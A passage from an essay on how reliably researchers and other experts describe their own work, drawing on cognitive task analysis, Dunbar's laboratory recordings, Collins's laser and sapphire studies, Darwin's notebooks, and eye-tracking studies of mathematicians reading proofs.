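The surgical lists differ from simple pools of this kind. Sullivan and colleagues kept only essential steps. According to *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery*, a meta-analysis, investigators commonly interview several experts and settle the final list by consensus. Surgeons performing an emergency procedure also probably differ less from one another than researchers debugging code do.

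Even so, the effect may have influenced the cricothyrotomy results. After all the prompting, the experts had described an average of only 31 of the 46 steps. The interviewer may have failed to draw out the other 15, or the experts may not use them. If an expert used only those 31 steps, the 20 he described without prompting were 65% of his procedure, and he omitted 35% rather than 56%. The true omission rate without prompting is probably between those two figures. This estimate assumes that the list was complete and that the interviewer's suggestions didn't lead any expert to agree to a step he doesn't use.

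Feldon's 48% avoids the problem because he measured participants against their own steps. It still depends on how finely he divided the work, since a coder who splits "choose the participants" into four steps will find more omissions than one who counts it as a single step. It also comes from one conference paper about a simulated task. But the figure is about research and is a minimum, so "about half, and perhaps more" seems a better summary for researchers than 70%.

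### Taking an expert back through one hard case

*Advancing the practice of cognitive task analysis* (Yates and Feldon, 2011) found over 100 methods labeled cognitive task analysis. One of the most common is the *critical decision method*. *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research*, a systematic review, found that 23 of 35 studies of how experts manage a clinical problem used it.

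*Understanding Clinician Macrocognition*, a study of doctors who treat congenital heart disease, describes the method as a semi-structured interview about a challenging incident. The expert recounts the incident from memory, and the interviewer tries to bring out cues and patterns that someone less experienced might have missed. An interview with the researcher who traced a failed training run to a badly chosen setting might go as follows.

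1. The interviewer asks for one difficult case in which her own judgement made a difference. She chooses a run that failed in March.
2. She tells the story from beginning to end, and the interviewer arranges the events on a timeline and goes over it with her. At first she says that she looked at the error curve and lowered the setting. The timeline shows two days between these events, and she remembers that she spent the first of them checking the data.
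3. The interviewer takes each decision in turn and asks what she could see at that moment, what she took it to mean and what else she considered doing. She says that the error rose too suddenly for the data to be at fault.
4. The interviewer asks what-if questions, such as what she would have done if the curve had been smooth, or what a new student would have missed.

This works much better than asking someone what her work involves, because it gives her specific memory cues, and the timeline exposes gaps that would go unnoticed in a fluent story.

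The what-if questions are riskier, because she can only answer them by inference. If asked what a new student would have missed, she may name a cue that separates experts from beginners, whether or not she used it in March. A careful interviewer can keep these answers apart from her memories, but they may look the same in the finished table of cues and decisions. Investigators can also show the account to other experts and ask whether they would have relied on the same cues and what they think is missing.

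The critical decision method concentrates on unusual cases. *Applied cognitive task analysis* is a more streamlined set of interviews that suits ordinary work. The interviewer asks the expert to break the task into parts, then asks about the kinds of knowledge each part relies on. *Designing for implementation*, a study of screening for partner violence in Canadian trauma care, combined the two. The critical decision method showed how staff recognised cues and adapted under pressure in atypical cases, while applied cognitive task analysis covered their usual roles and the flow of information between them. Research needs both kinds of interview because a scientist's most memorable decisions may have little in common with her routine ones. A forecaster who hears only about the memorable ones will misjudge how much each skill matters.

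Both methods belong to the tradition of naturalistic decision making, which studies people making hard choices in real settings. Militello (2026), one of the originators of applied cognitive task analysis, reviews more than thirty years of her work in it. Much of the work in this tradition deals with incidents that last minutes or hours. Research is harder to study in the same way, partly because the analysis takes so long. Sullivan and colleagues spent about 30 hours on the colonoscopy analysis and cite an estimate of 30 to 35 hours for each hour of expertise. At the lower rate, analysing a researcher's forty-hour week would take 1,200 hours, or thirty working weeks. Anyone who interviews researchers in this way therefore has to choose a few decisions from a long project or accept less detail about each.

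### Twenty-nine decisions

Price, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *A Detailed Characterization of the Expert Problem-Solving Process in Science and Engineering*, chose breadth over detail. They interviewed 52 successful scientists and engineers from a range of fields. Each described how they had solved an important problem of their choice from their own work, and Price and colleagues searched the interviews for decisions. They found that the same 29 decisions framed the process in every field. These include what simplifications to make, what information to collect, how far to believe a result and whether an anomaly matters.

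A list like this is more useful to a forecaster than the usual answer about having ideas, because each item is close to a capability requirement. People also find it harder to skip the parts that don't fit their usual description of research when they have to account for a real project.

The number 29 shouldn't carry much weight, though. An earlier list from what appears to be the same project, presented in 2019, had around 40. The difference probably reflects how the analysts divided and merged decisions more than what scientists do. In the 2020 preprint, Price and colleagues describe the decisions as interlinked, but a list doesn't show how people go back and forth between them. Someone who collects data, distrusts it, changes a simplification and collects more data has made several of the 29 decisions more than once, and the order may have mattered a good deal.

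The agreement across fields is striking, but it shows only that the results are consistent. The interviews were retrospective, and Price and colleagues analysed them in terms of decisions, so the results would naturally be decisions. If a biologist noticed that a cell looked odd before she had decided anything, the analysis might record only that she "decided whether the anomaly mattered" and omit the noticing. Everyone in the sample was also successful. Less successful researchers may make the same 29 decisions less well, in which case the list describes research without showing what makes someone good at it.

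Price and colleagues partly answer this. They found that experts in all the fields made the same decisions but used predictive models specific to their own field. To decide whether to believe a result, for example, a chemist needs some idea of how the apparatus and the molecules behave. The list of decisions therefore leaves most of the knowledge unstated. Wieman and Price have since proposed a template for assessments in which an examiner can observe people making particular decisions. This would provide evidence of how well people make them, which an interview cannot.

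### An experiment about cola

Schraagen's research on experimental design shows what happens when researchers know which general decisions to make but lack the specific knowledge. He collected concurrent reports by recording people as they thought aloud while working. In *How experts solve a novel problem within their domain of expertise*, Schraagen (1990) gave 19 people a deliberately vague problem. In the problem, the maker of Coca-Cola had received complaints about the taste and wanted to know exactly what people taste when they drink it, compared with Pepsi and a house brand. The participants had to describe a suitable study in as much detail as possible.

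The beginners were undergraduates who had designed one or two experiments, and the intermediates were graduate students who had designed three or four. The design experts had at least ten years' experience in areas of psychology other than the senses. The domain experts had at least ten years' experience in sensory psychology, so the problem was fairly easy for them.

| | Beginners | Intermediates | Design experts | Domain experts |
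|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Average time (minutes) | 5 | 9 | 13 | 14 |
| Average number of statements | 27 | 60 | 66 | 68 |
| Average number of solutions | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Statements about design principles | 20% | 20% | 22% | 7% |
| Moves between statements that switched to another goal | 38% | 42% | 45% | 20% |

Design principles are rules, such as varying the order in which people taste the drinks, that keep unwanted influences out of the results. Schraagen predicted that the domain experts would build these principles into their designs without mentioning them, and the domain experts did make far fewer statements about them than the design experts (about 5 each, compared with 15). Yet *How experts solve a novel problem in experimental design* (1993), the journal version of the study, rates the design experts' solutions as considerably lower in quality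 than the domain experts'.

The domain experts produced the best experiments but talked least about the principles that make an experiment sound. Ranking skills by how often these experts mentioned them would therefore put experimental control near the bottom. The experts may have left it out because the skill had become automatic. Or the standard methods of sensory psychology may already include the controls, leaving the experts nothing to decide. In that case, the skill belongs partly to the field's methods and only partly to the individual. This distinction would matter to anyone building a machine to do the same work, because the machine could learn a standard method from a textbook but would have to learn an individual's habits some other way.

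The samples were tiny, and the difference in how much the four groups talked about principles was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). Contrary to Schraagen's prediction, the beginners devoted as large a share of their statements to principles as the design experts did. He also classified the statements alone, arguing that his keywords made the process fairly objective.

Schraagen's other main result is that both groups of experts organised the work roughly as he expected. He expected them to understand the problem, choose a general research method, work it out in detail and check it against design principles, stepping back at most one stage at a time. The beginners' moves between these stages were no different from a nearly random pattern. So when the design experts worked on an unfamiliar problem, their reasoning was still well organised, but its content was worse. This fits Price and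 colleagues' finding that the decisions are general but the knowledge behind them is not. It also suggests that a list of decisions describes the part of expertise that carries over most easily to a new problem, but omits knowledge that the quality of the work depends on heavily.

The recordings also captured some strategies in use. One design expert imagined that he had already run the study and asked what he could do with the data. He said that if he didn't know, perhaps he shouldn't do the experiment at all, and that this was always his approach. Because he applied the rule while stating it, his claim is much more believable for this problem than it would be in an interview, though not for the rest of his career.

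### What the method takes on trust

The critical decision method still depends on memory. A surgeon who watches a film of the procedure can check his account against it, but a scientist describing a project from two years ago usually has nothing comparable. She also knows how the project turned out, so if an anomaly led to a discovery, she may remember taking it seriously from the start even if she didn't.

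The interviewer and the analyst add judgements of their own. More questions bring out more steps, but they can also lead an expert to believe he had a reason for something he did out of habit. Using several independent analysts could show how much the list depends on who draws it up, but Sullivan and colleagues had only one analyst. Other experts who check the account can catch idiosyncrasies and plain mistakes, but not a mistaken belief that the whole profession shares.

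Few studies test the accuracy of interviews directly. In the review of clinical and health services research, 73 studies collected data through interviews and 2 compared the interviews with a gold standard for the procedure. Even a gold standard often comes from more interviews. It's also hard to generalise from one study to another. Yates and Feldon point out that existing classifications group methods mostly by procedure rather than by what they produce, so investigators can easily pick an unsuitable method and struggle to compare results.

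Most of the favourable evidence comes from teaching. If students who learn from the interviews do better than students who learn from an expert's unaided explanation, the interviews have presumably recovered something useful. The paper on neonatal resuscitation cites a meta-analysis with a large average effect (a Hedges's g of 0.871, or almost nine-tenths of a standard deviation). But Feldon and Stowe, in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts*, point out that earlier studies confounded the source of the content with the design of the teaching, so students who received the fuller content may also have received a better-organised course. Five of the studies in the meta-analysis of surgical training measured gains in knowledge without a control group, so they can't separate the effect of the interviews from the effect of being taught at all.

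Even a clean trial would show only that the list of cues helps students learn the skill, not that it describes how experts exercise it. Students might learn faster from cues that experts don't use, just as a beginner can learn to ride a bicycle from instructions that no cyclist follows. Testing the description requires evidence from when the work was done. For the researcher and her failed run in March, that could mean comparing what she told the interviewer with her notes from those two days and with the record of which settings she changed and when.

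## What laboratory observation and notebooks show about scientists

Researchers can rarely check a scientist's story of a discovery against a recording, because nobody knows in advance which day to record. The psychologist Kevin Dunbar therefore spent a year following four leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university, as he describes in *How scientists think* (1997). He chose projects that had only just started or were about to, when neither he nor the scientists knew which would succeed. Most studies of discovery start from a known success and work backwards.

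Dunbar spent the first four months attending everything and decided that the best place to record was the weekly laboratory meeting, where one member presents recent results and the others ask questions and suggest explanations and experiments. The scientists think aloud without being asked because they are talking to each other, and the recording doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Dunbar interviewed the presenter before each meeting about what the data meant and what should come next, taped the meeting, and interviewed the presenter again afterwards. He also read grant proposals and drafts of papers. By the end of the year he had data on 19 projects.

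People with a background in molecular biology transcribed the tapes. Coders divided the talk into statements of about a clause each and grouped these into larger steps of reasoning, much as Ericsson and Simon treat the speech of people who think aloud. Independent coders checked the results.

### A discovery on tape

One of the discoveries happened during a meeting that Dunbar was taping. He disguised the diseases in his account to protect the laboratory, but the reasoning is still clear. A postdoctoral researcher was studying two autoimmune diseases in hamsters, one of the heart and one of the joints, each caused by a different kind of immune cell. Everyone assumed that each kind of cell was drawn to its own organ and started the disease there. But the postdoc had found both kinds of cell in both organs.

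The director asked how that could happen, and the postdoc said he didn't know. The director then asked what the two kinds of cell had in common that might let them into the heart. The postdoc thought of a colleague's experiments and suggested a chemical feature that both might share. Others added inferences, found that the explanation didn't cover all the results, and tried again. They had assumed one mechanism but ended up with two, one for getting into an organ and a separate one for starting the disease. Another postdoc applied the new model to the human disease, and the group altered the model to fit.

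One week later, and again after one, three and nine months, Dunbar asked the postdoc how the discovery had come about. The postdoc never mentioned the analogies from the meeting, or that several people had done the reasoning together.

Dunbar concludes that the postdoc had forgotten, which is plausible because in interviews after other meetings the scientists rarely remembered the analogies they had just used. But the evidence is one man's answer to one very general question. He may have taken "how was the discovery made?" as a question about cells, and so given the biological argument and left out who said what as irrelevant. Dunbar doesn't report asking anything more specific, such as whether a colleague had suggested part of the answer. The postdoc also had some reason to tell the story as his own.

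### What scientists' stories get wrong about analogies and accidents

Popular accounts of discovery give a large role to analogies from distant fields. Ernest Rutherford supposedly understood the atom by comparing it to the solar system, and August Kekulé supposedly found the ring structure of benzene after picturing a snake. Dunbar counted the analogies in 16 meetings, four from each laboratory. He included a comparison only if the speaker used it to explain something or to carry over a feature from one thing to another.

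Dunbar found 99 analogies, about six per meeting. In 40 of them the scientist compared two things within the same organism, and in 57 the scientist made a comparison with another organism. Only two came from outside biology, one of which compared a chance laboratory result to a monkey typing Shakespeare. Scientists used both to explain a point to colleagues, and they used two more that Dunbar found elsewhere in his recordings the same way. None of the four helped anyone form a hypothesis.

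Dunbar suggests that scientists may use distant analogies to explain a discovery to an audience, and that the analogy then becomes part of the story of how they made it. He cites historians who argue that the solar system and snake analogies played no part in the discoveries. Four cases are too few to show how distant analogies usually work, but the other 97 are good evidence that such analogies are rare in this kind of research.

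The recordings also show how the scientists found their comparisons. People in psychology experiments are bad at thinking of useful analogies from outside the problem, but Dunbar and Blanchette report in *The in vivo/in vitro approach to cognition* that scientists in meetings often draw on structural rather than superficial similarities. In 31 of the biologists' 57 comparisons with other organisms, someone had searched a database for genes with a similar sequence to the one being studied, then inferred that the gene might do what its relatives do. A biologist could truthfully say that her work requires a talent for analogy without revealing that a database search often supplies the analogy.

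Scientists also like to say that discoveries happen by accident. Dunbar and his student Lisa Baker looked at four meetings of one laboratory, in which presenters reported six experiments with 70 conditions. Of these conditions, 22 gave expected results, 18 gave unexpected results, and 30 were exploratory, meaning that nobody had predicted a result. The scientists' predictions therefore failed 45% of the time. Times Higher Education reports that more than half of the experiments discussed in six years of Dunbar's recordings gave unexpected results. Surprises were clearly routine, although the two figures count different things and Baker and Dunbar had picked their laboratory partly because it had many unexpected findings.

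The group also paid attention to unexpected findings. Expected findings led to 23 exchanges between the presenter and others, about one each, while unexpected findings led to 176, or almost ten each. Ten of the 18 unexpected findings contradicted the scientist's hypothesis, and eight of these ten led to a new hypothesis. This is quite unlike the laboratory experiments in which students look for evidence that fits their guess and ignore the rest. However, the method may overstate how much attention surprises receive, because the coders counted a finding as unexpected only if the scientist had predicted something else or expressed surprise. They wouldn't have counted an odd result if the scientist had made no prediction and passed over it without comment.

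Early in a project, scientists ignored surprising results that contradicted a minor assumption they had made to get the experiment working, but pursued those that contradicted a central belief of the field. Later in a project, they pursued both kinds. A scientist who puts a discovery down to luck therefore leaves out the skill of deciding which surprises to follow up.

Scientists' accounts may also give individuals too much credit. In one talk in a laboratory that studied HIV, a postdoc drew 11 general conclusions from his data, and his colleagues narrowed, extended, replaced or rejected seven of them. Across the recordings from that laboratory, 30% of inferences combined premises from at least two people. If a forecaster asked the laboratory's members separately what skills the work needs, the members might well describe their own reasoning and leave out how other people correct it.

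Dunbar's choice of meetings probably inflates that figure, because reasoning in a meeting is much more likely to be shared than reasoning at a desk. Trickett, Trafton and Schunn point out that his work has concentrated on group meetings in molecular biology. The tapes also leave out what people thought but didn't say. Nersessian, who also studies research laboratories, sees problem-solving there as the work of a system of people, tools and culture, and describes Dunbar's analysis of cognition as more traditional. On her view, even a complete transcript of the talk would miss some of the thinking.

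The laboratories Dunbar studied were also all successful. He says their leaders shared a willingness to take risks, and according to the blog post *How real science labs work* (2014), his 1995 chapter on the same research recommends that scientists combine high-risk and low-risk projects. But without a comparison group of ordinary laboratories, we can't tell whether the leaders of ordinary laboratories took fewer risks or took just as many and were less lucky.

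### Lasers that would not work

The sociologist Harry Collins tested scientists' written accounts by finding out whether other scientists could use them. In *The TEA Set* (1974), he studied the TEA laser, a gas laser that runs at atmospheric pressure, which a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. It was small and fairly cheap, and someone who had built one before could put together the simple version in a few days. Because a TEA laser either works or doesn't, it was also convenient for a sociologist to study.

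Collins interviewed members of seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and later five in North America. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. Everyone who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from a person who had all the details but had never built the laser himself.

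In a later Q&A with *Physics Today*, Collins described one detail missing from the written accounts. The wire from a large capacitor to the upper electrode had to be short, because a long wire has too much inductance (resistance to changes in current). People who had seen a working laser built a frame to hold the heavy capacitor close to the electrode, but people who had only a circuit diagram naturally put it on the bench, which made the wire too long. The diagram was correct, but circuit diagrams don't show the lengths of wires.

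Experts could also, in good faith, specify more precision than the work needed. One laboratory described the shape of its laser's electrodes with a set of equations, which gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. Another laboratory tried to do this and couldn't. Meanwhile, a British group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape using templates, and an American group built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

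They could hardly have known better, because nobody understood the device well. One of the scientists who had developed it told Collins he had four conflicting theories of how it worked. Collins concedes that he had picked an unusually favourable case. The field was so new that its craft knowledge hadn't yet become part of anyone's training, and much of it was visible in the hardware. In an older field, such knowledge might pass unnoticed from supervisor to student.

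### Measuring sapphire

Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, followed more delicate work, the measurement of sapphire's Q. A crystal's Q measures how slowly its vibrations die away. Physicists wanted a material with a very high Q for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. A group at Moscow State University had claimed for about 20 years to have measured Qs of up to 400 million in sapphire. Until the summer of 1999, nobody elsewhere had measured more than about 50 million.

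The experimenter hangs a small cylinder of sapphire in a loop of thread, pumps out the air, makes the crystal vibrate and times how long the vibration takes to die away. This is harder than it sounds because energy leaks into the thread, the clamp and the remaining air, and any leak lowers the measured Q.

In 1998 members of a Glasgow University group spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, then spent a week in Glasgow. They didn't measure a high Q on either visit. The Glasgow group then tried 20 different suspensions on a crystal he had left them, before learning from him that it wasn't as good as he had said. They still trusted him because they had watched him work. He returned in June 1999, and after another week they measured a Q of over 100 million.

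Checkhov used very fine silk instead of the piano wire the Glasgow group had used, and hung the crystal on a much shorter thread. He settled for a poorer vacuum in trial runs, which halved the pumping time, and then made tiny adjustments for days before accepting a result as final. The thread also needed grease. One method was to draw it across the bridge of the nose or behind the ear, and some people's skin turned out to work better than others'.

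The Moscow group had already published some of this. In their book, they recommended a film of fat, such as pork fat, where the thread touched the crystal. They also included a drawing of a crystal on a very short thread, but Collins notes that a reader could easily take the drawing for a schematic diagram. The Glasgow physicists could have seen both details without realising they mattered.

Collins calls knowledge tacit if scientists can pass it on through personal contact but either have not put it into words or find it hard to do so. He divides tacit knowledge into five kinds and places several of the sapphire examples under more than one.

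| Kind of knowledge | Why the written account lacks it | Example from the sapphire work | How someone else might get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The scientist keeps it back, or the journal has no room | The vacuum used in trial runs | Ask in confidence, or in more detail |
| Mismatched salience | Each side attends to different variables, so neither raises it | The very short thread | Watch each other work |
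| Ostensive | Showing or feeling conveys it, but words and pictures don't | How much grease is enough | Stand beside the person |
| Unrecognised | The scientist does it without realising that it matters | Aspects of the clamping and the choice of thread | Copy the whole routine, or wait for better theory |
| Uncognised | People do it without knowing how, as when they form sentences | None that mattered, as both groups already shared it | Long apprenticeship |

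Scientists could state the first two kinds if someone asked the right question. They may never be able to state the last kind, though Collins notes that philosophers disagree about this. They can state unrecognised knowledge once someone discovers that it matters.

Most of what the Glasgow group lacked in the sapphire case could be put into words once someone had noticed it, and Collins's article does so. Only a small part seems to have been hard to describe, such as how a thread looks with the right amount of grease on it. So when researchers say that part of their work is impossible to explain, the reason may often be that nobody has asked them about the relevant detail. Such knowledge is still hard to collect, because an interviewer would have to know which of countless details to ask about.

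Collins and Evans, in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, say that people can gain tacit knowledge only through social interaction. Even if this is true, people can sometimes reach the same result without that knowledge. Collins mentions an Australian group that reported an independent replication of the Russian measurements in July 1999, and an American group that seems to have measured high values in glass by an entirely different method. Checkhov's knowledge was needed to do the work his way, but perhaps not to do it by other methods.

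Collins also suggests that scientists should report in their papers how hard the work was. They could record how many months and attempts the first success took, and how many attempts a typical measurement still takes. Without these details, someone trying to repeat the work may expect a result in a week and conclude after a month that the original claim was false. He thinks scientists leave them out because, under present conventions, including them would look like weakness.

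### Darwin's memory and Darwin's notebooks

Notebooks let us check the accounts of scientists whom nobody recorded at work. Charles Darwin wrote his autobiography for his family in his sixties, almost forty years after he began work on the origin of species. In *Charles Darwin from his Autobiography*, he says that he opened his first notebook in July 1837, worked "on true Baconian principles", and collected facts on a large scale "without any theory". Francis Bacon had taught that scientists should gather observations widely before they generalise.

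Barrett (1974) transcribed several of Darwin's notebooks in *Early writings of Charles Darwin*, with a commentary by the psychologist Howard Gruber. Darwin began notebook M, on the human mind, in July 1838 and marked it "private". Its first pages look like a collection of facts, mostly his father's stories about patients, but within a few pages he is arguing from them. If a tune can lie dormant in someone's memory for a lifetime, he writes, it isn't so strange that memory should pass unconsciously from one generation to the next, as instincts do. Later he doubts that free will exists, and finds an argument for materialism in the effect of cold water on a person's mood.

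Notebook M grew out of the notebooks on species that Darwin had begun a year earlier. Gruber's argument about these, as outlined by the study-guide publisher SuperSummary, is that Darwin developed and abandoned at least two other theories before he read Thomas Malthus on population in the autumn of 1838 and arrived at natural selection. In one, simple forms of life came into being with a fixed lifespan and died out all at once.

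So the memoir is wrong, at least if "theory" means any general explanation. Darwin may have meant only that he didn't yet have the theory he ended up with. Or he may have forgotten the theories he abandoned, as one would expect after forty years. Baconian collecting was also the respectable way to do science, so he had good reason to describe his work that way in public. He had little reason to do so in a memoir for his family, but by then he may have believed his public version.

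Historians can go wrong with the same documents, because even a securely dated notebook is weak evidence of why someone did or didn't act on an idea. Many have written that Darwin put off publishing for twenty years because he feared the reaction. *Mind the Gap* (2007) argues that there is no clear evidence for this, and that he was busy with other work he had always meant to finish first.

The historian Frederic Holmes went through the laboratory notebooks of Hans Krebs, the biochemist who worked out how the liver makes urea. He read the notebooks from the early 1930s almost day by day and discussed them with Krebs himself. In a short account of the discovery, Krebs found that an amino acid called ornithine greatly increased the output of urea, and so saw that the reactions must form a cycle. The notebooks record months of further experiments between that observation and the explanation.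 Trickett and colleagues cite work by Kulkarni and Simon, who drew partly on Holmes's reconstruction and found that some famous scientists used surprising results as the starting point for important discoveries.

Michael Faraday's notebooks on electricity and magnetism show how he tested ideas. Ryan Tweney argues, as Trickett and colleagues report, that Faraday had a strategy of "confirm early, disconfirm late". He first looked for results that supported a new idea, and tried to refute it only once it had some support. David Gooding repeated some of Faraday's experiments, because a notebook entry may omit details of handling wires and magnets that its writer took for granted.

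Faraday, Krebs and Darwin were all extraordinarily successful, and they left records good enough to study. Perhaps many forgotten scientists also protected their early ideas from refutation, but wasted years on bad ones. Dunbar found that laboratory books leave out many of the key steps in a discovery, and he warns that reconstructions from them can create myths about creativity. A notebook would also lack the kind of analogies and suggestions from colleagues that his postdoc failed to mention.

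### The same work described for different audiences

In *Opening Pandora's Box* (1984), the sociologists Nigel Gilbert and Michael Mulkay studied why one scientist would describe the same piece of work in two ways within a short time, a difference that memory can't explain. They interviewed biochemists who had worked on how cells capture energy, a topic of long and bitter controversy, and compared the interviews with the scientists' published papers.

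In their papers, the scientists presented their conclusions as following from the data and hardly mentioned the people involved. In the interviews, they talked about hunches, rivalries, stubborn colleagues and skills that can't be written down. They switched between the two styles within one conversation, usually citing the evidence to explain why they were right and an opponent's personality or poor technique to explain why he was wrong.

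Gilbert and Mulkay thought that the interviews and the papers were both ways of talking suited to an occasion. They didn't take the interviews as the true version, and they thought a sociologist couldn't combine the two to find out what had really happened. This seems too pessimistic where an independent record exists. Dunbar's tape shows who made which suggestion, and whether the lasers in Collins's study worked didn't depend on anyone's account. But it is a fair warning to anyone who has only what scientists say and write.

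The biologist Peter Medawar had already criticized papers in a 1963 radio talk, "Is the Scientific Paper a Fraud?" He was objecting to their order, not accusing scientists of inventing data. Methods and results come before the discussion, as if the scientist had gathered facts with an open mind and then wondered what they might mean. Medawar thought scientists begin with an expectation, which determines what they look at. He was criticizing the same Baconian picture that appears in Darwin's memoir.

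Collins's article on the TEA laser may misrepresent how its argument developed. It opens with a theory of tacit knowledge and presents the laser study as an illustration. In an interview decades later, Collins recalled that he had never heard of tacit knowledge when he wrote the article. He said he added the idea and the title after a referee, who turned out to be Mulkay, told him that this was what the article was about. This recollection may also be unreliable, because he gave it long after the events and to an audience that enjoys such stories.

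Nearly all the laser builders began by telling Collins that anybody was welcome to look round their laboratory. When he asked more detailed technical questions, some admitted that they withheld information they remembered. They answered what visitors asked but volunteered nothing, knowing that a visitor wouldn't know what to ask. One said that he had always told the truth, but not the whole truth.

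Some of the error in researchers' accounts therefore comes from the circumstances in which they give them, and the memory aids that help in cognitive task analysis won't remove it. A timeline of the project can remind a scientist of a day she had forgotten, but it gives her no reason to mention that the idea came from a student, or that she ran the experiment only because the equipment was free. Changing who asks the questions, and what they know, helps more. One laboratory let Collins see apparatus that it had kept from a visiting scientist, presumably because Collins wasn't a competitor, and he knew enough physics to notice an incomplete answer. Forecasters who interview staff at AI companies are in a weaker position if the staff have trade secrets to protect and expect their answers to be published.

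## What mathematicians say and what they do

A mathematician leaves less for an observer to record than a biologist does. She needs no equipment, can work for days without writing much down, and publishes a proof that rarely shows how she found it. Most of what people believe about mathematical thinking therefore comes from mathematicians' own descriptions, which go back more than a century. Investigators have only recently begun to check some of these descriptions against recordings of eye movements, speech, blackboard work and brain activity.

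### Sudden illumination and thinking without words

The most famous description comes from Henri Poincaré, who lectured on mathematical invention to psychologists in Paris in 1908. He recalled his work, around 1880, on what he called Fuchsian functions. Their values stay the same under certain transformations of the variable, much as a sine wave's do when it is shifted by a full cycle. He spent a fortnight trying to prove that no such functions could exist. Then one evening he drank black coffee, couldn't sleep, and felt ideas colliding until some locked together. By morning he had shown that one class of the functions did exist.

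Some time later, Poincaré was stepping onto an omnibus at Coutances during a geological excursion when he realized that the transformations he had been using were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. Nothing in his earlier thoughts seemed to have led to the idea. He felt certain that he was right, carried on with a conversation, and checked the result when he got home.

Poincaré concluded that after a period of hard work the mind goes on combining ideas unconsciously, and that a sense of beauty lets only the promising combinations through to consciousness. He could report where he was when the idea came to him, but he couldn't have observed the unconscious combining, so that part is a theory. Other theories fit the story about as well. A few days away may have weakened his attachment to a bad approach, or he may have thought about the problem on the journey and forgotten it. He was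 also telling the story almost thirty years later.

A partial record survives in three supplements to the essay Poincaré entered in an 1880 prize competition of the Paris Academy of Sciences. The historian Jeremy Gray found them in the Academy's archives about a century later. In the first, from June 1880, Poincaré already makes the connection with non-Euclidean geometry. So he was right that the connection came early in the work, but the supplement can't show whether it came on the step of an omnibus or what led up to it.

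Jacques Hadamard (1945) collected more testimony for *The Psychology of Invention in the Mathematical Field*. A Swiss journal had sent mathematicians a long questionnaire at the start of the century, but Hadamard thought too few of the respondents had made notable discoveries. He asked mathematicians working in America about the mental images they used. He reported that nearly all of them avoided words and even algebraic symbols while thinking, and relied on vague images. Among the exceptions, George Birkhoff said he pictured algebraic symbols, and George Pólya, known for his advice on solving problems, said the decisive idea often came with a well-chosen word.

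Hadamard described the images he used for Euclid's proof that there is always a larger prime. To find a prime larger than 11, one multiplies all the primes up to 11 and adds 1. None of those primes divides the result, so it must have a larger prime factor. Hadamard saw the primes as a confused mass, their product as a point some way off, and the product plus 1 as a second point just beyond the first. He saw the new prime as a place between the mass and the first point. He said he needed these images to hold the argument together. But they contain none of the arithmetic, and someone who had only the images would not know why the proof works. Hadamard's description may therefore be accurate and still leave out most of what he needed to know.

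Albert Einstein answered Hadamard's questions in a letter that Hadamard printed as an appendix. He wrote that words "do not seem to play any role in my mechanism of thought". He worked with signs and more or less clear images, some visual and some muscular, which he could reproduce and combine at will. He had to search laboriously for words only at a later stage.

Einstein was in his sixties and generalising about his whole career. Hadamard chose whom to ask, gave no proper count of the answers, and already believed that he himself thought without words. Many of the people he asked had presumably read Poincaré. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that they were right. Einstein's letter is more believable on whether words passed through his mind than on whether they helped to produce the theory of relativity. Even Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to,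 but the second question is about causes, and Einstein had no special means of answering it.

### Whether mathematicians skim

Researchers have had more success with a more modest claim by many mathematicians, that they skim a proof for its general structure before reading it line by line.

For *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?* (2008), Weber asked eight research mathematicians to think aloud while judging short arguments in number theory, and then interviewed them about how they check proofs. One said he read through the proof "to get the flow of it" and then went back for the details. Another said he first tried to get an overview of the argument.

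Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011), in *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, interviewed nine more senior mathematicians, who talked about finding the big idea in a proof and seeing how its parts fit together. From both sets of interviews, they proposed that mathematicians read proofs in two ways. They zoom in to work out how each line follows from earlier ones, and zoom out to treat a whole passage as a single move and ask whether the moves add up to the theorem. Mejía-Ramos and Weber (2014) then surveyed 118 mathematicians in leading American departments online. Of those who responded, 92% agreed that it was "not uncommon" for them to skim a proof in a respected journal for its main ideas before reading it line by line.

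Weber's recordings had already given some reason to doubt the interview accounts. Seven of his eight mathematicians did begin with the structure of an argument, but in his examples they noticed from the opening lines that it was a proof by contradiction, or looked down the page for a second case. This takes much less work than reading the whole argument through. Weber later confirmed to the mathematics education researchers Matthew Inglis and Lara Alcock that nobody in the recordings had started by reading for an overview in the way the interviews described.

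Inglis and Alcock (2012) tested the claim with an eye tracker in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*. A reader's eyes rest on one spot for about 150 to 500 milliseconds (a fixation), then jump to another. Readers take in nothing during the jump. The method assumes that people mostly attend to what they are looking at.

Twelve mathematicians and 18 first-year students read six short arguments on a screen and decided whether each was valid. On average, the mathematicians first looked at the last line halfway through their reading time, later than expected if they had skimmed the argument first. The students first looked at it 66% of the way through. These figures hardly changed for a proof by contradiction with two separate cases, where an overview should have been useful. Afterwards, one mathematician said that she would typically scan through a proof before reading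 it line by line, but her eye movements did not match that description.

The recordings also show mathematicians doing something they are less likely to mention, which is moving repeatedly between lines. They did this about 50% more often than the students (79 times per proof, compared with 53), mostly going back and forth between neighbouring lines. Inglis and Alcock think the mathematicians were looking for the unstated reasons that connect one line to the next. To test this, they divided the steps of a nine-line argument into those that need such a reason and those that don't, and counted how often each reader went back to the previous line and returned. On average, mathematicians did this 14.9 more times for steps that need a reason than for steps that don't, and students only 5.0 more times.

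This is suggestive, but the argument had six steps that needed a reason and two that didn't. If the figures are totals, as they seem to be, anyone who looked back equally often at every step would have a higher count for the six steps than for the two. Mathematicians looked back more overall, so the difference between their two counts would be larger than the students' even if they ignored where reasons were missing.

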